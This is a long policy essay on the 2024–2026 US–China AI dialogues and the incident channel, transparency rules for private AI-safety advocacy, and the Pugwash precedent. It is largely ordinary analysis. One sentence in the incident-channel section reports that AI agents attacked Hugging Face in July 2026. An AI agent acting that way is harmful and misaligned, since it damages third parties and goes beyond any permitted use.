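Six months later Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, says the Geneva talks "produced" this agreement. Hass's account makes that hard to believe without more evidence. The first meeting could have gone badly and still revealed that agreement was possible on this subject, but the presidents' advisers could also have settled the matter through other contacts.

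In May 2024, before the agreement, Shanahan named AI in nuclear command as one of his reasons for joining the dialogues, which shows that experts were discussing the subject with Chinese counterparts or wanted to. The United States had already publicly committed itself to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so its position cannot have come from those meetings in 2024. China's decision to agree still needs explaining, and no public source attributes it to an expert dialogue.

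The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, a gap of nearly two years. Experts continued to meet, but their meetings did not restart the official talks during that time.

### The official talks resume

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

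Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called in January for the official US–China dialogue on AI to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Edelman says that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had also raised the danger of non-state actors using AI to make biological weapons. That concern closely matches Bessent's stated aim, but by May officials could have reached the same view from the news. Both governments had just seen from Anthropic's Mythos what a hacking model could do, and a Chinese think tank close to the state cited Mythos in an essay published on the day Trump arrived.

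Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying on 24 September that the first exchange had just taken place, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States. According to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the exchange. The two men deal with each other mainly on trade, and the agenda of that round included tariffs and investment.

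#### The incident channel

Xi's state visit to Washington ended the next day. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November. The American account was similar, but according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence".

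The incident channel has the best documented link to unofficial work of any step so far. On 12 May, Xiao Qian, who helps to lead the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published a list of narrow subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. The list included communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents, and she warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Four months later, the two presidents agreed to something very close to her proposal.

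But others besides Xiao had the idea. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai recommended incident reporting and crisis communication two days later. The scientists in Venice had asked for international emergency preparations in 2024, and hotlines between nuclear powers are an old idea. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave both governments a new reason to want a warning system. Xiao's article shows that someone in a track-two dialogue had the idea early and could pass it on, but not that officials got it from her.

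The agreement also left out details that such a channel needs. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line. It is unclear whether a stolen model, a break-in by AI agents or a market crash would qualify.

#### Two agendas for November

A Chinese negotiator gave a simple reason for the missing details, which was lack of time. The state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, spoke to Chinese negotiators and to a core participant in the track-two talks. It listed three subjects for November:

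- a shared way to classify AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't
- a place for AI governance in wider international discussions, so that more countries have a say.

Bessent expected a different agenda, in which the two sides would compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. The two agendas are compatible, since people who test models need to know which risks matter. But American officials could have come to discuss testing methods and found Chinese officials ready to negotiate reporting deadlines. Hass had warned in July that mismatched agendas had ruined the Geneva talks.

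The two sides may have settled some of this privately, but on 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said only that technical-level conversations had taken place and that there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on American television that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented this as one of the trip's main achievements.

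The Chinese account was much vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the White House had not yet published an account. The claim of a military agreement therefore rests largely on Bessent's interview.

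If Bessent is right, the agreement goes further than the 2024 nuclear agreement because it also covers major conventional operations. But neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The word "involved" covers both a commander who approves a week of strikes in advance and one who confirms every target.

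Experts had worked on these questions well before the summit. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had proposed extending the nuclear agreement to other nuclear powers and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. The Thailand group had spent years on autonomous weapons and concluded that principles achieve little without standards for testing and investigation. The presidents agreed on a broad principle but published no such standards. The Shenzhen agreement therefore covers a subject the experts had worked on, but its reported content does not reflect what they had learned. This is weak evidence that the experts influenced the agreement, although officials could still use their drafts if they decide to write rules.

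United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. Press reports up to early December do not make clear whether that round took place. Meanwhile, outside experts kept suggesting subjects for it. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

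Trump and Xi should have another opportunity soon. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump said Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. It would be their fourth meeting of the year, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Agreeing on what counts as an incident, or naming the offices at each end of the channel, would be a bigger advance than another statement about human control.

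### Whether Chinese participants speak for themselves

Sceptics say track two is lopsided. American participants can criticise their own government and often do, while Chinese experts mostly work for universities and institutes that depend on the state. If the Chinese experts repeat official positions, the Americans share their honest opinions but learn nothing they could not have read.

The participants' own accounts support part of this. The former official in the Thailand group recalled an argument about acceptable error rates with "a Chinese official", although the meeting was supposed to be for non-officials. The same American was sure that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the US team.

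The published views of Chinese experts also tend to suit their government. Cai, for instance, warns that China would not accept being made part of assessment frameworks that the United States alone defines. At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, rejected recent calls for more caution from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and said that development matters more than anything else.

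Defenders of the dialogues answer that close ties to government make Chinese participants more useful for some purposes. An independent critic in Beijing might be franker, but nobody in government would ask for her report. The former official in the Thailand group thought even the spies were useful in this way, because a written intelligence report would carry the American message to Beijing faster. This defence holds if the aim is to pass messages, but not if an organiser wants independent technical judgement.

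The best evidence on how much initiative Chinese experts have is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. It examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit, and describes it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes. At first, its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions, and it had a much smaller role in testing models within China.

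The study traces the association to a group of well-connected experts who had taken part in international discussions of AI risk for years. On this account, they helped to build an institution that their government then accepted, rather than just reciting a government line. But they could do so only because the government found them acceptable and they stayed within its limits. A Chinese participant can therefore be sincere about catastrophic risk and still be unable to criticise Chinese policy during the exchanges.

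The study is weaker evidence that foreign dialogues caused any of this. Chinese experts wanted a counterpart to the institutes that Britain and the United States had publicly announced in 2023, and they could have built one without attending any private meetings. Guest also co-wrote the 2023 handbook that recommends such dialogues, so he is not a neutral judge of their value.

Western participants are not fully independent either. Staff of OpenAI or Anthropic have an employer to protect, and a retired general who briefs the Pentagon before and after a meeting is almost its messenger. But unlike Chinese participants, Americans can usually publish their disagreements with their government afterwards.

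### Talking past each other

Shanahan concedes that delegations can misunderstand each other for a long time. When he joined the talks in about 2020, the two sides were trying to agree on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They were "talking past each other", he said, because the Chinese meant something different by "autonomous weapons". The two sides grasped the difference only after both wrote down their definitions. Translating ordinary words also caused trouble, since one side's "system" might become "platform".

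A sceptic can reasonably ask why it took so long to discover this, and whether other misunderstandings remain. The usual reply is that such mistakes do the least harm in unofficial talks. If two governments sign a rule on autonomous weapons and mean different things by it, each may later accuse the other of cheating. It is therefore useful for experts to find the ambiguity first, even if they agree on nothing.

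That reply depends on officials learning from the experts, but the Shenzhen accounts give little sign that they did. Bessent spoke of military operations, whereas the Chinese government spoke of AI in general. Perhaps the officials knew of the difference and chose vague language so that both leaders could claim success. Anyone who relies on the agreement needs to know whether the vagueness was deliberate.

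### Chip controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Sceptics fear that safety talks will weaken these controls. Chinese officials could make cooperation conditional on access to chips, and American officials who want a successful summit might enforce the controls less strictly beforehand.

The official dialogue makes this worry more serious because its first round took place inside the trade talks, under the same two men who negotiate tariffs. Some of the Chinese experts also link AI security to trade. Cai, for example, argues that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict cloud services, open-source models or scientific exchange. Chinese companies have got round the chip controls partly by renting computing power through the cloud.

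The Shenzhen summit went ahead in November 2026 despite new US chip controls. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to them. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China.

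China's commerce ministry said that the rule violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on several minerals that American manufacturers need, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman was still attacking what he called a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

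This shows that the two governments can discuss AI risks during a dispute over chips, but the talks may still affect the controls. The United States acted just after the president's party had lost the midterms and amid a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips, so the political pressure to be tough was unusually strong. Under less pressure, the administration might have waited until after the summit. Nobody knows how strict the rule would have been without the talks.

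Enforcement of the rule will be a better test than its wording. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If American officials stop policing those routes shortly before each summit, the sceptics will have a strong case.

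The objection applies less to unofficial dialogues, because a professor or a retired general cannot offer a chip licence. But participants can still influence opinion at home, and an American who values the relationship may come back more sympathetic to Chinese complaints about the controls.

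## Keeping private influence open to outside checking

If an expert returns from an unofficial dialogue with changed views and passes them on to officials, nobody outside those conversations can trace the effect. The same problem arises with a memo to a minister or a private talk with a developer. It harms different people, who need different kinds of disclosure.

Although citizens can vote a government out, they cannot judge who influenced its decisions unless they know which meetings took place and who attended. The discussions themselves could stay private.

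Experts cannot correct advice that they never read. They need the content, and it matters less to them who wrote it.

People excluded from private negotiations have no say in what is decided. Ebner and colleagues observe that bilateral agreements between governments and AI companies now settle many of the most important questions. Latin American countries depend on foreign technology firms and have no regional framework for governing AI, so their citizens live with the results of agreements they had no part in. Publishing a memo two years later does not help them, because they needed a chance to comment before the decision.

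An organisation's supporters cannot tell whether it says the same thing in private as in public. A case from industry shows why they might want to know. In 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper for EU officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The following spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured the world calling for AI regulation. *TIME* obtained the paper through a request for official documents and published it in June 2023. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a company can want regulation and still dispute which systems count as high-risk, but readers could compare them only after the paper was published.

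### One non-profit, four meetings a year

Suppose a small non-profit meets one minister on 12 January, 20 April, 14 July and 6 October 2026 to argue for compulsory testing of frontier models. Its policy director spends 21 hours on each meeting, including preparation, and sends a memo afterwards. How much of this becomes public depends on the country.

#### Britain

The non-profit does not have to register as a lobbyist. Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients and are above the £90,000 threshold for value-added tax (Wingate, *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says*, July 2026). The Ethics and Integrity Commission, the government's ethics watchdog, heard that the register captures 4 to 6 per cent of lobbying. Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) compares it with registers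 in Canada, Germany, Ireland, Scotland and the United States, all of which cover organisations that lobby through their own staff.

The minister's department does have to publish the meetings. Under the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025), departments release each quarter's list up to three months after the quarter ends, so the January meeting would appear by 30 June, as much as 169 days later. The entry would give the minister's name, the date, the non-profit's name and the purpose of the meeting, including any policy affected. It would not include the policy director's name or what she asked for.

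These lists are useful. lgonza used them to count the AI industry's meetings with ministers. But they have gaps that matter to safety organisations:

- Departments leave out a meeting if disclosing it would engage certain exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, such as those for national security and policy-making.
- Meetings with government advisory groups do not normally appear, so an expert who joins one can see the minister without leaving an entry.
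- A department can list a large roundtable under a collective name.
- The Cabinet Office's *Special advisers transparency publications* cover gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, so a non-profit's meeting with a minister's political adviser leaves no trace.
- Backbenchers are not ministers, so these lists would not show any of ControlAI's briefings for them.

Deleted messages are another gap. In March 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked the commission to review lobbying after a scandal over Peter Mandelson, his former ambassador to Washington. Wingate notes that the documents released about Mandelson's appointment contained few messages from Starmer, because he had set WhatsApp to delete his messages automatically.

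The commission recommended registering all lobbying, including messages and contacts with special advisers, and raising the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000. This needs a new law. *Call for rules on MPs second jobs and lobbying* (Black, 2026) relays a newspaper report that a Labour MP planned to use a debate on 25 November to press the government to act on the recommendations.

Opponents worry about the burden. When the House of Lords debated a narrower bill, the Conservative peer Baroness Finn said it would discourage charities and businesses "from engaging freely with ministers", according to Nation.Cymru's *Proposed law would shine ‘sunlight’ on UK Government lobbying*. Four short entries a year would be little work for the non-profit in the example. Her objection is stronger against a duty to log every message and phone call, which would burden organisations with few staff the most.

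#### The United States

The nearest American equivalent is a meeting with a cabinet secretary. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts about regulations, executive orders and other federal policies as well as legislation, as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025) explains. But according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation that lobbies through its own staff has to register only if it meets both of these conditions:

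- at least one employee makes more than one lobbying contact and spends 20 per cent or more of her time on lobbying over any three-month period
- the organisation spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, or expects to.

Research and preparation count towards both conditions if staff intend to use the work in lobbying. If the policy director works 480 hours a quarter at $75 an hour, her 21 hours take up 4.4 per cent of her time and cost $1,575. The non-profit meets neither condition, and no general law requires the secretary to publicly disclose the meetings, so all four could stay out of the public record.

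She could lobby far more without the non-profit having to register. If she spent 40 per cent of her time on lobbying and nobody else there lobbied, the cost would be $14,400 a quarter (192 hours at $75), still under the limit. If the non-profit did have to register, its quarterly reports would list its lobbyists, the issues they lobbied on, the agencies they contacted and roughly what it spent, but not which official she met, when, or what she asked for.

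The definition of an official leaves another gap. It includes the president, everyone in the president's executive office and the heads of departments, but not most senior career officials, so an adviser who briefs the career official drafting a rule has not made a lobbying contact. In Congress, the definition includes anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" of a member or committee. A fellow paid by an outside foundation would therefore probably count as an official whom others lobby, and the foundation's payment would not be a lobbying contact.

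Enforcement is slow. Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that federal prosecutors received 3,566 referrals for missing quarterly reports from 2015 to 2024. About 63 per cent of them still awaited further action at the end of that period.

A separate law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, covers groups with outside members that the government sets up or uses to get collective advice. These committees need a balanced membership, and they generally have to announce their meetings, hold them in public and keep minutes. The act does not cover a single non-profit that gives its own opinion. It would probably apply if the secretary asked the policy director and nine other experts for a joint recommendation, but probably not if he asked each of the ten for a personal view. An official who wants to avoid public meetings can therefore seek the same advice one person at a time.

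#### The European Union

The EU's closest counterpart to a minister is a European Commissioner. Commissioners generally meet only organisations on the EU Transparency Register, which covers non-profits that lobby through their own staff. The non-profit would have to register before its January meeting and disclose its budget and main funders. The Commission would then publish the date, organisation and subject of each meeting within about two weeks. The Commission has applied similar rules to all its managers since 2025. The register does not cover meetings with national ministers, so an organisation such as CeSIA, which mostly deals with ministries in Paris, falls under French rules for that work.

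| | British minister | US cabinet secretary | EU commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the non-profit have to register? | no | no | yes, before the first meeting |
| Does the government have to publish the meetings? | yes, with exceptions | no | yes |
| How long after the meeting? | up to about six months | – | about two weeks |
| What does an entry show? | organisation, date, purpose | – | organisation, date, subject |
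| Are the non-profit's funders on record? | not through these rules | not through these rules | yes |
| Does the memo become public? | only if someone requests it and no exemption applies | as in Britain | as in Britain |

None of these rules covers private advice to a company. If the policy director met the head of a frontier developer instead of a minister, neither would have to disclose the meeting in any of the three places.

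### Requesting the memo

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders ask for documents that public bodies hold. In Britain, anyone can request the memo once the non-profit has sent it to a government department, which normally has 20 working days to answer. The department can refuse if the memo relates to a policy it is still developing, but it must first weigh the public interest in disclosure. The American law covers executive agencies but not Congress, so it can't be used to obtain a memo sent to a senator. *TIME* obtained OpenAI's paper under the EU's rules on access to documents.

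Someone requesting records has to know what to ask for. In Britain they can start from the published list of meetings, but in the United States a journalist might first have to request the secretary's calendar. Nobody can obtain advice that the policy director gave aloud if no official wrote it down.

Officials may have to release an adviser's memos, so the adviser should write each one as if a critic will eventually read it. Some advisers will instead put less in writing, which makes bad advice harder to correct.

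### Americans who deal with foreign governments

Track-two participants sometimes worry about the Logan Act of 1799, which makes it a crime for US citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or with intent to defeat American measures. Congress passed the Act after George Logan, a political opponent of President John Adams, went to France on his own initiative to reduce tensions between the two countries.

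The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) found only two indictments under the act, in 1803 and 1853, and no convictions. One indictment was of a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article in favour of a separate western state allied with France. A federal court suggested in 1964 that the words "defeat" and "measures" were too vague, and the act may also violate the constitutional protection of speech. But the State Department has occasionally enforced it by suspending passports, so a participant could lose the ability to travel abroad without facing trial.

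The intent requirement protects most expert dialogues on AI. An American who talks with Chinese scientists about how to test a model for dangerous abilities is not trying to defeat an American policy. One who privately advises Chinese officials on how to resist US chip controls is much closer to the conduct the act describes. Participants usually state in writing that they speak only for themselves, which also helps, as does stopping any discussion that turns into bargaining.

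The act doesn't help outsiders check private influence, because it bans some conversations without making any of them public. It may even encourage people to keep quiet about harmless ones. In 1966 a scholar proposed turning it into a registration law, modelled on the one for agents of foreign governments, so that participants would have to disclose their contacts.

### What organisations can disclose voluntarily

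Since a small safety organisation can satisfy the law while revealing almost nothing, outside checking depends largely on what it chooses to publish.

The easiest step is to keep a public log of meetings, with the date, institution and subject of each. The log is most useful when readers can compare it with another record. If a British minister's return lists a meeting that the organisation's log omits, readers know that the log is incomplete. No such check exists for meetings with developers or American officials. An organisation could also hide an important conversation among many routine ones, or describe it only as "AI policy". Publishing only totals is an even weaker check. García Martínez has published how many parliamentarians she briefed, which shows the size of ControlAI's campaign but not who declined to support it or why.

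Publishing general positions helps supporters and experts check private advocacy if the positions are specific. An organisation that has published "We support testing before release" can privately accept voluntary tests without contradicting itself, but it could not do so if it had published "We want a law that requires outside testing, and we would oppose a voluntary scheme as a substitute." ControlAI does fairly well here, because it publishes the same statement that it privately asks legislators to support. Being specific is harder for an adviser who makes a different technical suggestion to each official, because a general position may hardly constrain the details.

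Releasing memos after a delay would let experts check the advice itself. The Federal Reserve releases its meeting transcripts after five years, which is too slow for AI. If RAND waited five years from the signing of President Biden's executive order to publish its advice on it, readers would not see that advice until October 2028, more than three years after Trump revoked the order. An organisation could instead release each memo six months after the government publishes or abandons the policy. It might still withhold embarrassing memos or give its most sensitive advice by phone. A numbered list of all its memos, released or not, would at least show how many it had withheld.

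Naming funders lets readers look for conflicts of interest, and METR's disclosure of its free computing credit serves the same purpose. Disclosure is less informative when one foundation funds much of a field, since its name appears throughout, or when money passes through an intermediary. It can also damage an organisation's reputation. Guest and colleagues cite the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. The conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism. An organisation that expects such a reaction has reason to seek other funders, but it may also be tempted to hide its current one.

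#### A reviewer who can read the memos

An organisation that cannot publish its memos could show them to an outsider under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer would compare the memos with the organisation's public positions and publish a short verdict. Supporters would then learn whether the two match, and no official would be exposed.

The reviewer needs to choose which memos to read, because an organisation that made the choice could leave out every memo that contradicts what it says in public. Suppose an organisation has written 100 memos in a year and five of them contradict its public statements. A reviewer who picks ten at random has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, and a reviewer who picks 30 has an 84 per cent chance.

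It is also difficult to find an independent reviewer because AI safety is a small field. Someone qualified to read the memos may have the same funder as the organisation or hope to work for it. The agreement should let the reviewer announce their resignation and publish a negative verdict without permission, much as an evaluator needs the right to publish conclusions about a model. The reviewer will still miss anything staff said but did not write down.

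#### Never contradicting public statements in private

A rule against contradictions requires no extra resources and gives staff a clear answer when an official wants to hear something else. García Martínez's advice to give every political party the same message works similarly.

The rule does not stop an adviser from leaving things out. Advisers are tempted to soften their warnings to officials, and a softened warning may still be consistent with everything the organisation says in public. A stricter rule would require staff to tell each official the organisation's main concern at least once and to record the date. An organisation can also satisfy the original rule by keeping its public statements vague.

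Outsiders cannot hear the conversations that either rule covers, so on its own each rule is only a promise. It becomes more credible if a reviewer checks the memos, or if officials know about the rule and can complain when staff break it.

### What secrecy can justify

Organisations that disclose their private conversations can lose access. Guest and colleagues report that President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided dealing with the Pugwash scientists because it feared attacks for associating with "communist stooges". An official today might likewise avoid an organisation that publishes every conversation, and would then hear less about AI risk. If other groups stay silent, the first to publish is also the only one to risk losing access.

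But this is stronger evidence about controversial partners than about lists of meetings. British ministers met AI companies and their allies hundreds of times even though departments published lists of the meetings. The published figures cannot show how many meetings never happened because someone feared being listed, but clearly many people were willing to be listed in exchange for access.

Publishing parts of a memo could also cause the harm that the adviser wants to prevent, for example if they describe how to get round a model's safeguards or which hospital systems an AI agent could break into. That is a reason to remove a paragraph or an appendix, but it seldom justifies hiding that the adviser met the health minister.

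Each reason for secrecy therefore supports hiding something different: the content, who said it, who attended, or that the meeting took place.

| Reason for secrecy | What it supports hiding | What the organisation can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker could suffer for a frank remark | who said it | the ideas, the guest list and the meeting |
| A participant could suffer for meeting a rival | that person's attendance, and any remark that would identify them | the meeting, a summary and the names of others who agree |
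| Details would help an attacker or a weapon-builder | those details | everything else |
| A company's trade secrets came up | those secrets | everything else |
| Officials are still weighing their options | the advice, until they decide | the meeting and who attended |
| A serious flaw has no fix yet | the details, and the meeting itself if news of it would alert attackers | the meeting and a summary, once a fix is available |
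| An official will attend only if nobody finds out | the meeting, for a limited time | the meeting and its subject, after an agreed date |

Organisations should label edited memos and summaries as incomplete, as organisers should with partial guest lists. Without a label, readers may not know that an organisation removed two paragraphs for security reasons, so they can't ask a reviewer about them.

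The hardest case is an official who insists on total secrecy. A Chinese expert or a junior civil servant may risk their career by attending a meeting. A minister has a weaker claim to secrecy, because voters are entitled to know whom he consults, and in Britain his department will normally disclose the meeting anyway. Before agreeing to hide a meeting with a minister, an organisation should ask what he fears. If he is worried about a premature headline, it can offer to list the meeting only after the policy comes out. If he never wants the public to know whose advice he took, the organisation has to decide whether to help him conceal the meeting.

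## Judging whether a private channel changed anything

An organisation that keeps its meetings secret gives up most of the evidence that they mattered. Suppose an adviser spends a year urging a ministry to make AI companies report serious incidents, and the ministry then does so. The official who drafted the rule may have relied on the adviser's memo, copied another country's law or reacted to a news story. If nobody publishes the memo and the official says nothing, outsiders cannot tell which.

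Other groups probably wanted the same rule, and several may honestly claim credit for it. If the rule needed both one group's draft and another's phone call to the minister, each group can say that the rule would not have been adopted without them. A funder who gave both full credit would count one rule twice. If either the draft or the call would have been enough, neither group was necessary, because the rule would have been adopted with only the other's help.

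Organisations also rarely announce their failures. If 40 organisations campaign privately with no effect, and each asks for something that has a 10 per cent chance of happening anyway, about four will get what they asked for. If only those four talk about their work, private advocacy will look effective.

Charbel-Raphael warns funders of the opposite mistake, a "legibility bias" against invisible work. CeSIA spent less than a day setting up an interview between Yoshua Bengio and a popular French YouTuber, and can report more than 600,000 views, but it has no such number for a memo. Funders who insist on numbers will therefore end up paying for interviews, though if they take private work on trust, they cannot tell which advisers are useful.

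### Counting citations

Charbel-Raphael's measure is the number of times official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. This is better than counting meetings, because the number rises only when an official does something, and outsiders can read the documents.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects to this measure. He argues that if officials mostly copy wording that was already acceptable, a high count may mean that the political climate has shaped the adviser's recommendations, instead of the adviser shaping the climate as intended. Charbel-Raphael says he takes this argument seriously.

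CeSIA says it got a question about unreasonable risks into the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire, but the question closely resembles wording in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, so someone else might well have proposed it. CeSIA's section on AI behaviour for UNESCO's report is better evidence that its work changed something, because the earlier draft had nothing on that subject.

How much a citation proves depends on how likely the wording was to appear anyway. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a memo was effective, meaning that the official relied on it. If it was, there is a 90 per cent chance that its wording appears in the final document. Let b be the chance that the wording appears if the memo was not effective. Once the wording has appeared, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the memo was effective:

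(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × b)

If b is 50 per cent, the answer is 0.18/0.58, or 31 per cent. If b is 5 per cent, it is 0.18/0.22, or 82 per cent. The difference is easier to see with 100 memos of each kind:

| | Common wording | Unusual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of appearing without an effective memo | 50% | 5% |
| Citations expected from 100 memos | 58 | 22 |
| Citations expected if nobody had sent the memos | 50 | 5 |
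| Citations added by the memos | 8 | 17 |
| Chance that the memo behind a citation was effective | 31% | 82% |

The common wording earns more citations but achieves less than half as much.

Unusual requests provide better evidence of influence, but they are not always the best ones to make, because officials are less likely to accept them. If an unusual memo has a 5 per cent chance of being effective, that chance rises to 49 per cent once its wording appears, which is still higher than for common wording. But 100 such memos would add only about four citations, half as many as the common ones would.

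Estimating b is the hard part. A funder can look at earlier drafts, other groups' submissions and similar documents from other governments. Citing an earlier official text in a memo reassures the official and makes the memo more persuasive, but it also makes it harder to credit the memo with the result. An organisation could also cheat by planting an odd phrase in its memos. If the phrase appeared in a law, that would show that an official had copied a sentence, but the policy might have been the same without the memo.

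### How the Pugwash conferences worked

Historians have had decades to study the same problem in the Pugwash conferences, the best-known unofficial meetings of the Cold War. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had a country lodge in the village, paid for the meeting on condition that they held it there.

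Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how tightly the organisers controlled these informal conferences. A small committee chose the guests, the place and the programme. Participants circulated papers in advance and talked for three to five days under the Chatham House Rule. The organisers set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged banquets, concerts and walks. They preferred to deal with sensitive matters in person or by telephone. The minutes of their own meetings were often little more than a list of agenda items, so the habits that protected participants also left historians with little written evidence.

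Soviet bloc governments chose the scientists they sent to Pugwash for political reliability, and briefed and debriefed them. Western scientists could criticise their governments but often struggled to get a hearing from them. Guest and colleagues cite this imbalance as a precedent for US–China dialogues on AI. The imbalance may have made Pugwash more useful, because a Soviet physicist who changed his mind could take the argument to people near the top of his government.

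### Losing and regaining Washington's trust

Eaton became a liability. He was friendly with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. That September he told reporters that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from communist China. Sachse calls the report of this remark the last straw for the three American members of the organising committee, and the American group eventually refused Eaton's money.

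Critics called Pugwash a communist front, and a US congressional subcommittee on internal security published a staff analysis of it in 1961. According to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, the State Department also forbade advisers to the government's arms control agency from pursuing contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

The American group struggled to replace Eaton's money. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises a study that his organisation, Open Philanthropy, helped to fund. In 1963 the group's leaders wanted $50,000 a year, about $410,000 in 2019 dollars, but in most years they had roughly half that. The Ford Foundation later gave about $20,000 a year for a time.

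But some people in the US government found the Pugwash conferences useful, especially after the 1960 Moscow meeting. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, took part, as did Henry Kissinger. A funder who judged Pugwash only by its bad reputation in parts of Washington would have missed that people close to the White House were using it.

### Did Pugwash help to bring about the 1963 test ban?

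British Pugwash (2025), the organisation's British branch, says the conferences "have been widely credited with laying the foundations" for several treaties, including the 1963 ban on all but underground nuclear tests.

The best-known archival evidence comes from Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who gained access to Soviet records in Moscow. His *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) quotes a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban and the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

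Millionshchikov wrote his report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so he had no need to impress foreigners. But Evangelista himself notes that the report was an attempt to justify continued government support. That makes it much like a grantee's report to a funder, and it deserves the same caution.

The test ban also has strong rival explanations. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The historian John Krige, one of the reviewers in Evangelista and colleagues, points out that even the State Department's short history links the treaty's origins to public concern about fallout. Joseph Rotblat, who helped found Pugwash, had spent years warning the British public about fallout. If public concern was decisive, Rotblat may have done more for the test ban through those warnings than through Pugwash's private conferences.

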